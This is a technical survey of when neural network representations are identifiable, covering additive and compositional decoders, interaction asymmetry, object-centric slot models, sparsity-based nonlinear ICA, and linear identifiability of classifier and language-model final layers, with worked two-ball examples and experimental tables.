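Suppose one ball is red and the other blue, and the training images show either both balls low or both high, with nothing in between. A network could use block A for the red ball in the low images and the blue ball in the high ones, and block B for the other ball each time. Block A's decoder would draw a red ball for low values and a blue one for high values. The decoders' outputs would add up to the correct image for every training example, and a small movement of one ball would affect only one block, but neither block would represent the same ball in every image.

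Path-connectedness prevents this swap. If the balls can move gradually from low to high, the swap would have to happen somewhere along the way. But the Jacobian changes continuously, so it can't switch from one assignment of blocks to the other without becoming non-invertible, which the assumptions forbid.

If the possible arrangements form a U-shaped region, the local theorem still allows the same value of block A to correspond to one ball position on the left arm of the U and another on the right. The proof rules this out by showing that the picture produced from each learned block equals the picture of one ball, apart from a constant image. The learned picture depends only on its own block, so if different positions of the ball always give different pictures, the position must also depend only on that block.

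The constant images remain undetermined, because adding a fixed pattern to one block's picture and subtracting it from the other's leaves the sum unchanged. In their experiments, Lachapelle and colleagues saw such patterns in the pictures from individual blocks but not in the sums.

### The two-ball experiments

They trained additive and ordinary decoders on 64-by-64 color images of two balls, using ten random initializations for each. In the first dataset, the balls moved only vertically and were never both in the upper half of the image. In the other two datasets, they moved in both directions. In one of these, the balls' positions were independent, except that images with overlapping balls were removed. In the other, the first ball's position determined whether the second was in the top left or bottom right quarter.

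The latent matching score measures how well each learned block predicts the true factors of the ball it is matched with. A perfect score is 100. An ordinary decoder has no blocks, so for the last two datasets the researchers tried every way of dividing its four latent variables into pairs and kept the best score.

| Dataset | Matching score, additive | Matching score, ordinary | Reconstruction error, additive | Reconstruction error, ordinary |
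|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical movement only | 91.5 | 70.6 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Both directions, independent | 92.2 | 53.9 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Both directions, dependent | 99.9 | 78.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Both decoders reconstructed the images well, so good reconstruction was not enough to separate the balls. The additive decoder had about twice as many weights, because each of its two parts was as large as the ordinary decoder. But the ordinary decoder's reconstruction errors were similar, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain its lower scores. The difference in scores is therefore good evidence that the additive architecture helped separate the balls.

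The experiments do not meet the theorem's assumptions exactly. The decoders used leaky ReLU units, which are piecewise linear and therefore not smooth. The third dataset produced the best scores even though it barely satisfies the path-connectedness assumption. Its two sets of arrangements touch only where the second ball is at the exact center of the image.

A few bad runs lowered the averages to 91.5 and 92.2, while the other runs were nearly perfect. In the worst run on the second dataset, the network drew only one of the balls, which anyone could see without knowing the true factors. In the worst run on the first dataset, the encoder split the connected set of arrangements into separate pieces. That failure is harder to spot because reconstruction errors on that dataset varied little between runs.

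Training can also fail to fit the data. Zaghw and colleagues trained one additive network as a reference and ten more on their ten-dimensional data. The reference and four of the others reconstructed the observations with a normalized error below 0.01, but the other six had errors of about 0.10, so the theorem does not apply to them. In the reference network, each block predicted its own group's factor s almost perfectly and the other group's s not at all. The blocks of the four successful networks matched the reference network's blocks one to one.

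The guarantee also assumes an error of exactly zero and doesn't bound how much mixing a small error, such as 0.01, allows. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) regard perfect identifiability as generally unrealistic for modern models. They define a weaker version that allows a set amount of error, though their results are not specific to additive decoders.

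### When the arrangements are disconnected

Lachapelle and colleagues also tested a dataset that violates path-connectedness. The balls moved only vertically, and the second ball was always in the lowest or highest quarter of the image. The additive decoder's average score was 69.5, compared with 91.5 when the arrangements were connected.

In the run with the median score, however, each learned variable still corresponded to one ball, and the blocks had not swapped balls. But the variable for the second ball did not rise or fall steadily with its height. The score for this dataset was a rank correlation, which penalizes any relationship that changes direction. A continuous invertible function must always rise or always fall on a single unbroken range, but on two separate ranges it can rise on one and fall on the other. So part of the drop may reflect a remapping that the definition of block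 recovery allows, and the score of 69.5 probably overstates how badly the balls were mixed.

### Scenes that are not sums

An additive decoder cannot draw one ball partly hidden behind another. Suppose a blue ball slides in front of a stationary red one. The red ball's block has not changed, so it still adds red to the covered pixels. To turn them blue, the blue ball's block would have to add blue and subtract red. But that block has no information about where the red ball is, so it would also subtract red when the red ball is somewhere else and the pixels need only blue.

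This is why the researchers removed overlapping balls from their data. Matthes and colleagues say that additivity also generally excludes shadows and reflections. It allows semi-transparent objects only if they do not refract light and their colors add exactly.

Networks designed to separate objects usually handle overlap with masks, which determine how much each block contributes to each pixel. Each mask depends on all the blocks, so these decoders are not additive, and the theorem explains their success only by analogy. The theorem still applies if a known invertible function is applied after the addition, because inverting that function recovers the sum. For example, if the blocks' outputs are multiplied, taking logarithms of the data turns the product into a sum.

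Additivity also suits objects better than attributes. Suppose one block holds a ball's color and another its position. The rectangle test fails again, because the images of a red ball on the left and a blue ball on the right add up to a different total from those of a blue ball on the left and a red ball on the right. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports that an additive decoder alone fails to separate attributes, objects, or the two together. The theorem covers only scenes that are exact sums and networks that fit them perfectly, so the failure with objects does not contradict the theorem but does suggest that its assumptions are hard to satisfy outside simple scenes.

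### New combinations of familiar parts

Within its limits, an additive decoder can correctly draw combinations of ball positions that never occurred together in training. Block recovery alone does not guarantee this. It works because each learned block draws the right ball in every position seen in training, up to constants that cancel when the blocks are added. Lachapelle and colleagues call this Cartesian-product extrapolation.

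The first dataset was designed to test whether a decoder could generate combinations of ball positions that were missing from its training data. No training image showed both balls in the upper half, but the additive decoder could generate such images in its best and median runs. On these images, its average reconstruction error was 0.11, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary decoder, and its matching score was 89.5, compared with 73.7.

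An ordinary decoder could separate the balls on all the training images and still draw nonsense for a new combination, because nothing constrains its output there. The additive structure provides that constraint, but it does not rule out physically impossible combinations. If two balls move along the same line and have each visited positions 1 and 2, the decoder will draw both at position 1 when given that combination, even if the balls are solid and could not both be there.

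The guarantee covers only the decoder. The encoder may still produce the wrong latent variables for a real image of an unfamiliar combination, as Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) also proves that additive decoders extend to new combinations, under a stricter assumption about the true decoder. It adds a training term to make the encoder consistent with the decoder on those combinations.

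### What remains free inside a block

Block A can still hold the sum and difference of the first ball's coordinates, because its decoder can undo the mixing before drawing the ball. It can also hold any other smooth, invertible remapping of the two coordinates, including a curved one, because additivity restricts only how the blocks combine.

Zaghw and colleagues asked how much this freedom matters to someone who wants to change the representation deliberately. They considered assignments of a concept to each block, where the concept's value depends only on that block and setting the whole block sets the concept. They proved that invertible remappings within blocks, combined with reorderings of the coordinates, preserve every such assignment if the person updates it to match. Any other transformation breaks at least one of these assignments.

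Mixing between blocks is harmful because no fixed setting of a block then places an object at a given position. With the sum-and-difference code, placing the first ball at (3, 1) always means setting block A to (4, 2). If block A instead holds the sum of the two balls' positions, putting the first ball at horizontal position 3 means setting the block's first coordinate to 5 when the second ball is at horizontal position 2, and to 7 when it is at 4.

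The researchers tested this on the five networks that had fitted the data. They changed the factor s in one block of the reference network, translated the new block values into the other networks' coordinates, and decoded the results. The outputs differed from the exact answers by a normalized error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. The additive architecture had separated s and u from the other pair of factors without labels, but it did not determine which direction within the block was s, so the researchers needed labeled examples to find out how s varied there.

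### Finer blocks or a more expressive decoder

If each block contains only one latent variable, the theorem guarantees that every factor is recovered separately, up to order and an invertible remapping of each. This division suits balls that only move vertically, but a decoder with such small blocks cannot reproduce the scene if the balls move in both directions.

| Division of the four latent variables | Scenes the decoder can draw | What the theorem could guarantee |
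|---|---|---|
| Four blocks of one | Sums of four pictures, each depending on one coordinate, so not a ball that moves in both directions | Each latent variable holds one coordinate |
| Two blocks of two | Two balls that do not overlap | Each block holds one ball, with arbitrary axes |
| One block of four | Any smooth scene, including partial occlusion | Nothing about how the information is divided |

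Lachapelle and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between identifiability and expressivity. Finer divisions give stronger guarantees but allow fewer decoders, and the best choice depends on the application. In the two-ball images, a designer would most like a guarantee that each coordinate gets its own latent variable, but the decoder this requires can't represent the data. The division also has to match the true one, and the researchers leave open whether a network could learn that division.

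## When modules must interact, and how many there should be

Additive decoders cannot draw scenes with occlusion, shadows or reflections. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, propose a weaker requirement that lets blocks of factors interact. Each block describes one concept, such as an object, an event or an attribute. They argue that the parts of one concept affect each other in more complex ways than separate concepts do. For example, a car can change position without disturbing the street around it, but moving only its front half would break the car. Separate objects can still interact, as when a shiny cube reflects a nearby cylinder, but the reflection doesn't change the structure of either object.

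### Orders of interaction

The complexity of the interaction between a factor zᵢ in one block and a factor zⱼ in another depends on the derivatives of the true decoder f.

- **Order 0, or no interaction:** in any given image, no pixel responds to both factors. At every pixel, (∂f/∂zᵢ)(∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0.
- **At most order 1:** a pixel may respond to both, but changing one factor does not alter its response to the other. The cross-derivative ∂²f/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ is zero.
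- **At most order 2:** changing one factor may alter the response to the other, but only at a constant rate. Every third derivative that involves both factors is zero.

For example, if a lamp of brightness b shines on a card of reflectance r, a pixel showing the card has the value br. The pixel's derivative with respect to r is b, which depends on the lamp, so the interaction exceeds order 1. The cross-derivative is 1 everywhere, so all third derivatives are zero and the interaction has order 2.

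The pattern continues for higher orders. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that a decoder whose blocks interact at order n or below must have the form

f(z) = Σ_B f_B(z_B) + Σ_{|α| ≤ n} c_α z^α.

The first sum is an additive decoder. In the second, each z^α is a product of factors with total degree at most n, and each c_α is a fixed image. For the two balls and n = 2, the decoder gains four terms that an additive decoder lacks:

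c₁x₁x₂ + c₂x₁y₂ + c₃y₁x₂ + c₄y₁y₂.

Interaction asymmetry holds if, for some n, different blocks interact at most at order n, but however a single block is split in two, its parts interact at order n + 1.

### Compositional decoders

When n = 1, no products of factors from different blocks remain, and the formula reduces to an additive decoder. The case n = 0 is the *compositional* decoder, introduced earlier in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023). With this decoder, each pixel in any one image responds to at most one block, but a pixel can switch from one block to the other as the balls move. Lachapelle and colleagues showed that every twice-differentiable compositional decoder is additive. An additive decoder need not be compositional, because two semi-transparent balls whose colors add can affect the same pixel.

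A compositional decoder could still put two objects in one block. To rule this out, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues require each object to be irreducible, which they define by comparing ranks. The rank of a set of pixels is the number of independent ways small changes to the block can alter them. A ball that moves in two directions has rank 2. Each half of the ball also has rank 2, because its pixels alone show movement in both directions. Since the ranks of the halves add up to 4, which is more than the rank of the whole ball, the halves share information and belong to one object.

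The person who stands still and waves both arms fails this test. The whole picture has rank 2, one for each arm's angle, and each arm has rank 1. The arms' ranks add up to the rank of the whole picture, so the arms share nothing and count as two objects under the criterion.

### Why a divided concept leads to a contradiction

The proof for compositional decoders relies on counting variables. Suppose a network has two blocks of two variables and reconstructs every image of the two balls perfectly, but block A draws the left half of the red ball and part of the blue one. Each pixel can depend on only one block, so block A must contain the positions of both balls to draw its share, which takes four numbers when it has only two. Either the network loses information, which contradicts perfect reconstruction, or some pixel depends on both blocks, which contradicts the restriction on the decoder.

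For higher orders, suppose training has divided the red ball's factors between blocks A and B. By assumption, any two parts of the ball's true block interact at order n + 1. The learned decoder must reproduce that interaction to reconstruct the images, but it allows interactions only up to order n between A and B.

This argument has a gap, because a change of variables might remove an interaction. Suppose the two arm angles are recorded as their sum and difference. Every pixel of either arm now responds to both numbers, so they appear to interact, but the interaction disappears when we return to the separate angles. The theorem therefore requires the interaction within a block to remain under every invertible linear change of variables in that block. It also requires certain derivatives of the decoder to be linearly independent across blocks, much as the additive theorem does.

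Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove the result for n = 0, 1 and 2 and conjecture that the same strategy works for larger n. For the two balls, their conditions require at least 10 observed dimensions at order 1 and 22 at order 2, which images easily exceed. The training arrangements must also be connected, as with additive decoders.

They also prove that a decoder of this kind extends to new combinations of familiar parts if it separates the blocks on the training data. The same polynomial applies everywhere, so its behavior on the combinations in the training data determines its behavior on the rest. The result holds only if the limit on interactions also holds outside the training data.

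### Reflections, faces and sentences

The polynomial makes the exact condition much stricter than the informal principle. When two balls are far apart, they do not interact, so the cross-derivatives between their blocks are zero throughout a region of arrangements. But a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere, which would mean that the balls do not interact when they overlap either. No finite order can therefore exactly describe occlusion that begins when one ball slides in front of another, or a reflection that vanishes when the cylinder moves away. The theorem covers only interactions that follow one rule everywhere, like that of the lamp and the card, though the informal principle may well be true of reflections too.

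Complete occlusion causes a separate problem. If the blue ball completely covers the red one, moving the red ball slightly leaves the image unchanged, so the decoder is not one-to-one and no encoder can recover the red ball's position. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) proves identifiability results that hold even when every image has several possible codes, for piecewise affine decoders and latent variables that follow a mixture of Gaussians. However, these results leave an affine map of the whole latent space undetermined, and such a map can mix the latent variables of the two balls.

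Whether the criterion treats a face as one object depends on what varies in the images. If only the eyelids and mouth move in a set of passport photographs, each has one factor and affects its own pixels. The ranks then add up to the total number of factors (1 + 1 = 2), so the criterion treats the eyes and mouth as separate objects. If the head also moves in two directions, the face has four factors. The pixels around the eyes have rank 3, two for the head and one for the eyelids, and so do the pixels around the mouth. Since 3 + 3 is more than 4, the criterion now treats the eyes and mouth as parts of one object, although a person would see a face in both sets of photographs.

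Attributes can reverse the asymmetry. Suppose one block holds a ball's brightness r and another its horizontal position x. A pixel then has the value r·m(x), where m(x) is the fraction of the pixel that the ball covers. For a block with only one variable, the theorem measures interaction within the block by the pixel value's higher derivatives with respect to that variable. The pixel value is linear in brightness, so those derivatives are zero for the brightness block, while the interaction between brightness and position is as complicated as the ball's outline. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that attributes such as position may not satisfy their assumption.

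Sentences fit even less well. The last word determines which sense "bank" has in "the bank was muddy" and "the bank was hiring". If each word had its own module, the meaning of one module would depend on its interaction with another, and there is no obvious reason to expect anything more complex inside the module for "bank". Words are also discrete, so the derivatives in the definitions do not exist. The researchers say it is unclear how to apply their principle to abstract concepts such as democracy.

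### Soft penalties in place of the theorem's conditions

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues tried building the polynomial formula into the decoder for higher orders, but found such decoders hard to train even on toy data. They also thought the form was too restrictive for realistic images, and the right value of n is usually unknown. They therefore used two soft penalties instead, which only approximate the theorem's conditions.

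Their decoder is a transformer that computes each pixel from the blocks, or *slots*, using attention weights that add up to 1. The interaction penalty multiplies the weights of every pair of slots at each pixel. With two slots, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a penalty of 0.25, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, and weights of 1 and 0 give zero. The weights come from a softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero, so training can approach a penalty of zero but not reach it. The penalty also discourages all interaction between slots, including the interaction a correct decoder needs to render reflections.

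The capacity penalty is the usual VAE term that discourages latent variables from carrying unnecessary information. It substitutes for the theorem's requirement that the network have exactly as many latent variables as there are factors, a number designers rarely know.

The researchers compared this model with networks that use slot attention, an encoder designed to separate objects. *MetaSlot* (2025) explains that the slots compete for parts of the image. In each round, a softmax divides every location among the slots, and each slot is then updated with an average of the locations, weighted by its share of each. One comparison network paired this encoder with a spatial broadcast decoder, which draws each slot separately and combines the pictures with masks.

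Each image in the Sprites dataset has two to four simple shapes, which rarely overlap, on a black background. Each image in the CLEVR6 dataset has two to six rendered objects that cast shadows and reflect one another. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over three random seeds, of the slot separation score (JIS), which measures how far the most influential slot dominates each pixel. A score of 100 means that only one slot affects each pixel.

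| Encoder | Decoder | Penalties | Sprites | CLEVR6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Transformer | None | 57.0 ± 6.5 | 54.8 ± 2.9 |
| Transformer | Transformer | Interaction only | 73.8 ± 3.3 | 51.6 ± 4.8 |
| Transformer | Transformer | Capacity only | 92.8 ± 0.7 | 80.3 ± 0.3 |
| Transformer | Transformer | Both | 95.0 ± 1.7 | 83.8 ± 1.0 |
| Slot attention | Transformer | None | 73.6 ± 1.2 | 63.1 ± 0.8 |
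| Slot attention | Spatial broadcast | None | 91.4 ± 0.6 | 95.3 ± 0.6 |

The capacity penalty produced most of the improvement. On Sprites it raised the score from 57.0 to 92.8 by itself, and the interaction penalty added only 2.2 points. On CLEVR6 the interaction penalty alone did not help. It lowered a second score, which measures how well the slots' pixels match the true objects, from 92.7 to 79.2, though results varied widely between seeds.

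The researchers found that the capacity penalty can reduce interaction between slots on its own, which may explain these results. But Rolínek and colleagues showed that the same penalty also makes VAEs favor particular axes by accident. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations, so it is only weak evidence that limiting interactions separated the objects.

The last two rows differ only in the decoder, and they show a much larger effect of wiring. The spatial broadcast decoder, which draws each slot separately, raised the CLEVR6 score from 63.1 to 95.3, while the match between slots and objects barely changed (95.4 and 97.0). However, this decoder failed to draw the reflections, where more than one slot should affect a pixel, so a higher score on this dataset is not always better.

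### Restricting the encoder instead

Many networks have no decoder, so it would be useful to impose the same structure on an encoder. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, show that this is generally infeasible. A decoder's inputs are latent variables, which the designer divides into blocks, and the limits on interaction refer only to those variables. An encoder's inputs are pixels, and the possible images form a thin, curved surface within the space of all pixel values. They prove that when there are at least as many pixel values as the cube of the number of factors (64 for the two balls), the first and second derivatives of a correct encoder at a given image can be almost anything. The encoder has structure only along the surface of possible images, and the designer does not know the shape of that surface for combinations missing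 from the training data.

All the encoders tested on photorealistic synthetic images of animals scored close to 100% on familiar combinations. On new pairings of animals and backgrounds, two encoders trained with labels scored almost zero and one trained without labels scored 7.9%. On new pairings of two animals, the scores were between 95.9% and 99.9%. The animals in those images never covered one another, which is the order-0 case, where the encoder's structure is simpler.

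Encoders pretrained on large image collections did much better on new backgrounds. So did methods that used a decoder, either by searching for latent values that reproduce the new image or by training the encoder on new combinations generated by the decoder. The decoder in these tests had a soft interaction penalty, but the researchers also report good results with less constrained decoders. The penalty is therefore not the only possible reason for the improvement.

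### Blocks of the wrong number or size

The theorems about blocks assume that the network's blocks match the true ones in number and size. Some mismatches cause poor reconstructions, which makes them easy to notice. If an additive decoder for the two balls has one block of three variables and another of one, at least one ball's coordinates are split between the blocks, and the decoder cannot draw that ball. Having too few blocks can't be detected this way. If three balls share two large blocks, the decoder can still redraw every image, but one block will hold two balls.

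Spare capacity is just as hard to notice. Suppose the additive decoder has a third block, C, also with two variables. Blocks A and C can both store the red ball's position and each draw the ball at half brightness, while block B draws the blue ball. Their outputs add up to a perfect image, but two modules store each coordinate of the red ball. Changing block A alone moves one faint copy of the ball and leaves the other in place. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the network has six latent variables for four factors.

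Object-centric models usually have spare capacity. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues first trained 180 models on synthetic data whose dimensions matched the models'. Those that achieved both low reconstruction error and little overlap between slots recovered the true blocks, as their theorem predicts. They then tested three existing designs on images of two to four sprites. Each sprite had five factors, so an image had at most 20, but the models had four slots of 16 variables, or 64 variables. Models with lower error and less overlap still generally separated the sprites better, but the slots also contained information about other sprites, which the decoder apparently did not use.

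In such a model, the red sprite's slot contains the blue sprite's position, but changing that slot would not move the blue sprite. The slot separation scores in the table above cannot detect this because they depend only on how the decoder responds.

### Choosing blocks from the data

The number of objects usually varies from image to image. Many object-centric models handle this by using the same decoder for every slot, so they can add or remove slots. However, Lachapelle and colleagues note that their theory does not cover a variable number of objects. A shared decoder also produces the same image when two slots swap contents, so it is not one-to-one.

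Slot attention still needs a preset number of slots. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) discards surplus slots after training if their average attention falls below a heuristic cut-off. *QASA* (2026) scores the quality of each slot's attention during training and uses the scores to select which slots take part in decoding. At test time, all the slots compete, and the number that are assigned part of the image can vary. Both methods rely on attention maps, which show where a slot takes its information from. These maps are useful for counting objects, but they do not establish that a slot contains only one object.

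Other researchers try to learn how to group the latent variables. *Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2026) observes that some factors, such as color, need several dimensions. It replaces the VAE's standard Gaussian distribution with a model that sorts the images into clusters and the latent variables into groups at the same time. Its stated contributions are this model, a training method and experiments on handwritten digits and Shapes3D, so it offers a way to find groups but doesn't guarantee that they are the true ones.

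*SplitJEPA* (2026) proves a guarantee using paired data. It uses recordings of a robot pushing a cube, matched so that the task stays the same while the execution and surroundings vary. Learning to predict recovers the whole latent state up to a rotation or reflection, which may mix the part that stays constant across matched recordings with the part that varies. Requiring the constant part to agree across those recordings removes the mixing and leaves only rotations and reflections within each part. The network needs no decoder, but the boundary between the two parts comes from how the recordings were matched.

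### Sparse connections as an alternative

Instead of specifying blocks, a designer can also prefer decoders with few connections between factors and observed variables. Suppose sensor 1 responds to factors z₁ and z₂, sensor 2 to z₂ and z₃, and sensor 3 to z₁ and z₃. The decoder's Jacobian then has six entries that are not always zero. If a network stores z₁ + z₂ instead of z₁, it has to subtract z₂ to predict sensor 3, so that prediction depends on all three latent variables. This raises the number of such entries to seven, so a penalty on the number of connections favors the original factors.

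*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* turns this idea into a theorem, and *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends it. The main condition is that, for every factor, some set of observed variables has only that factor in common. Here, sensors 1 and 3 share only z₁. Further conditions exclude coincidences. For example, if sensor 1 measured only the sum z₁ + z₂, the mixed version would also have six connections, so the penalty would not favor either version.

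This condition fails when some factors always affect the same sensors, but *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner can still recover those factors as a block. It proves that, for any two sets of sensors, the factors affecting both sets can be separated from those affecting only one. Repeating this for many sets divides the factors into blocks according to which sensors they affect. Nobody has to choose the blocks in advance, and the factors can depend on one another. The method needs only a sparsity penalty during training. A designer who wanted to build the same restriction into the wiring would have to know which factors affect which sensors.

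*Position* (2026) outlines a related result for data in which each group of observed variables mainly reflects one latent block, such as a survey in which some questions measure mood and others measure sleep. Under further conditions, the data determine the grouping itself.

These results suit instruments with fixed roles, but not moving objects. In the Jacobian, a pixel is connected to a factor if it responds to that factor in any image. Since either ball can pass over any pixel, every pixel is connected to all four coordinates, and the connections are not sparse. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues draw this contrast with earlier work by Moran and colleagues, which used a fixed pattern of connections. A compositional decoder lets the pattern change from image to image, but the designer then has to supply the blocks.

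## What classifiers and language models determine about their own representations

The decoders in the block theorems have to reconstruct the whole input, while a classifier only has to predict a label and a language model only has to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Under mild conditions, accurate prediction still determines the representation in a network's last layer up to an invertible linear map, but such a map can mix all the modules together.

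### Equal predictions, linearly related representations

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that turn an input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers and assign each label y its own vector g(y). The score of a label is the dot product of the two vectors, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

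Most classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. In these models, f is everything before the last layer, and g(y) contains the last layer's weights for the label or token y.

Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every input.

1. Choose a reference label y₀ and divide the probability of another label y by the probability of y₀. Both models give the same ratio, and the denominators cancel.
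2. Take logarithms. This gives (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y₀))·f′(x).
3. Repeat this for M different labels, and make the difference vectors the columns of two square matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ.

The matrix A is the same for every input, so the two representations differ only by a linear map.

For example, let M = 2 and the labels be cat, dog and bird, with cat as the reference. The first model has the label vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and represents a photograph as (2, 1). The scores are 0, 2 and 1, which give probabilities of about 9%, 67% and 24%. The second model has the label vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). To give the same scores, it has to represent the photograph as (1.5, 0.5), which is half the sum and half the difference of the first model's numbers.

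If each coordinate is a separate channel, the first model has one channel for evidence favoring "dog" over "cat" and another for evidence favoring "bird" over "cat". In the second model, both channels mix the two. Any other invertible matrix would also work if the label vectors changed to compensate, so the theorem doesn't determine which feature a channel carries. A modular design could determine this only if its wiring ruled out the matrices that mix channels.

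### Too few labels

The requirement that L and L′ be invertible is called the *diversity condition*. It needs at least M + 1 labels, because one label is the reference and the other M supply the differences from it. The smallest version of GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and a representation of 768 numbers. A classifier with ten labels and 64 numbers in its last representation has too few. Its label vectors differ in at most nine directions, so what the representation holds in the other 55 has no effect on the probabilities.

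In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop the diversity condition and allow the two models to have representations of different sizes. They prove that the linear relation still holds between the parts of the representations that affect the output. The remaining parts can be any function of the input, so a channel that lies entirely in them could hold anything without changing a prediction.

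### Predictions that are only nearly equal

The theorem requires exactly equal probabilities, which two trained networks never have. Roeder and colleagues measured how closely a linear map could relate two networks' representations. In a simulation with 18 classes and a two-dimensional representation, the match approached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were more closely related than any of three earlier layers, as the theorem would suggest, because it covers only the layer to which the label vectors are applied. Most attention heads and other modules come before that layer, so the theorem does not cover them.

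Two models can also predict almost identically and have very different representations, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* In a version of their construction, each of four labels has a vector pointing in a compass direction: cat north, dog east, bird south and fish west. The model represents each photograph as a vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as its label's vector. A second model swaps the directions of dog and bird, for both the labels and their photographs. If the label vectors have length 10, both models give every photograph's correct label a probability above 99.99%. But the vectors for cat and bird photographs point in opposite directions in the first model and are at right angles in the second. A linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so no linear map can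 turn the first model's representations into the second's.

The models disagree about which wrong label is more likely, but they give all the wrong labels tiny probabilities, so the disagreement hardly affects the usual measures of fit. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with ten labels. Their result about near-perfect training loss assumes that each input has only one correct label. That assumption suits photographs better than text, where many words can follow the same beginning. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar representations.

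Nelson and colleagues report that pretrained models are nearly identifiable in practice, and that independent component analysis can resolve the remaining linear ambiguity. This method uses the statistics of the representation rather than the network's architecture.

### From another model to the factors

Roeder and colleagues relate two learned representations to each other. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that this leaves open how either one relates to the factors behind the data, and tries to answer that question for classifiers. Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, build on such results, which show that classifiers recover the factors up to linear mixing. Their preprint, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), lists two of the assumptions: the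 map from factors to representation is invertible, and every factor matters for the task. The second assumption fails, for example, when a classifier only has to tell cats from dogs but the images also vary in the color of the sofa.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove a related result for next-token prediction. They assume that discrete concepts, such as a text's language or topic, generate the text. Let c₁, c₂, … be all possible combinations of concept values. The representation of a text x is then approximately

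f(x) ≈ A[log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b,

where the vector in brackets lists the log-probability of each combination given the text so far. The representation thus reflects how likely each combination is, and A mixes these log-probabilities together.

The result assumes perfect prediction and the diversity condition, along with several assumptions about language:

- Once the concepts are known, the earlier text gives no further information about the next token.
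- The text and its next token together almost determine the concepts.
- For the tokens used in the proof, switching from one token to another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts, whether or not the earlier text is also known.

The first assumption is demanding because the concepts have to include everything in a passage that affects its next word. The last assumption makes the differences between tokens small, but the matrix A is built from those same differences, so the term that carries the concepts shrinks along with the error. The approximation is informative only if that term stays larger than the error.

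The number of combinations is also a problem for reading off individual concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, far more than the few thousand numbers in a typical representation. A therefore cannot be invertible, and the representation keeps only some mixtures of the log-probabilities.

In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that linear classifiers identified concepts more accurately when there were more observed variables from which to infer them. They then tested Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models with 27 counterfactual pairs, each differing in one yes-or-no concept. They compared the direction from one side of each pair to the other with the weights of linear classifiers trained to detect the concepts. Each direction aligned well with the classifier for the same concept and mostly did not align with the others. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it,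 because the researchers used the same pairs to compute the directions and train the classifiers, and unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway.

### Which changes of basis the wiring allows

A small network shows how wiring can restrict the mixing. From its input it computes four internal numbers, h = (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄), and then four outputs, o = Wh. h₁ and h₂ form channel 1, and h₃ and h₄ form channel 2. Both channels receive the whole input.

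A change of basis multiplies h by an invertible matrix S and replaces W with WS⁻¹. The new weights undo the mixing, as the scrambled decoders did, but the change is possible only if the network's wiring allows those weights.

A dense W permits all of them. For example, if h₁ = 3 and h₃ = 2, the network could store their sum, 5, in the first position and their difference, 1, in the third. An output that used h₁ can add half of each and still get 3.

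If W is block-diagonal, the first two outputs read only channel 1 and the last two read only channel 2. This change of basis then fails, because an output that depends on h₁ can't read the difference stored in channel 2. But the network can still replace h₁ and h₂ with their sum and difference, because both stay in channel 1.

A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is more restrictive. Suppose the two numbers in channel 1 are 3 and −1, which a ReLU turns into 3 and 0. If the channel instead carries the sum and difference of 3 and −1, which are 2 and 4, the ReLU changes neither. The next layer then reconstructs 3 and −1 rather than 3 and 0, so the output changes. Doubling one of the numbers before the ReLU and halving its weights afterwards still leaves the output unchanged.

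| Second layer | Applied to each internal number | Changes that leave the outputs the same for any weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Nothing | Any invertible mixing of all four numbers |
| Block-diagonal, with invertible blocks | Nothing | Any invertible mixing within each channel |
| Dense | ReLU | Reordering all four numbers and rescaling each by a positive factor |
| Block-diagonal, with invertible blocks | ReLU | Reordering within each channel and rescaling each number by a positive factor |

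The second row depends on the next layer. If another dense linear layer combines the four outputs, it can undo any mixing of the channels, and all the original freedom returns. This matters for language models because their last layer usually uses the whole internal vector to score each token.

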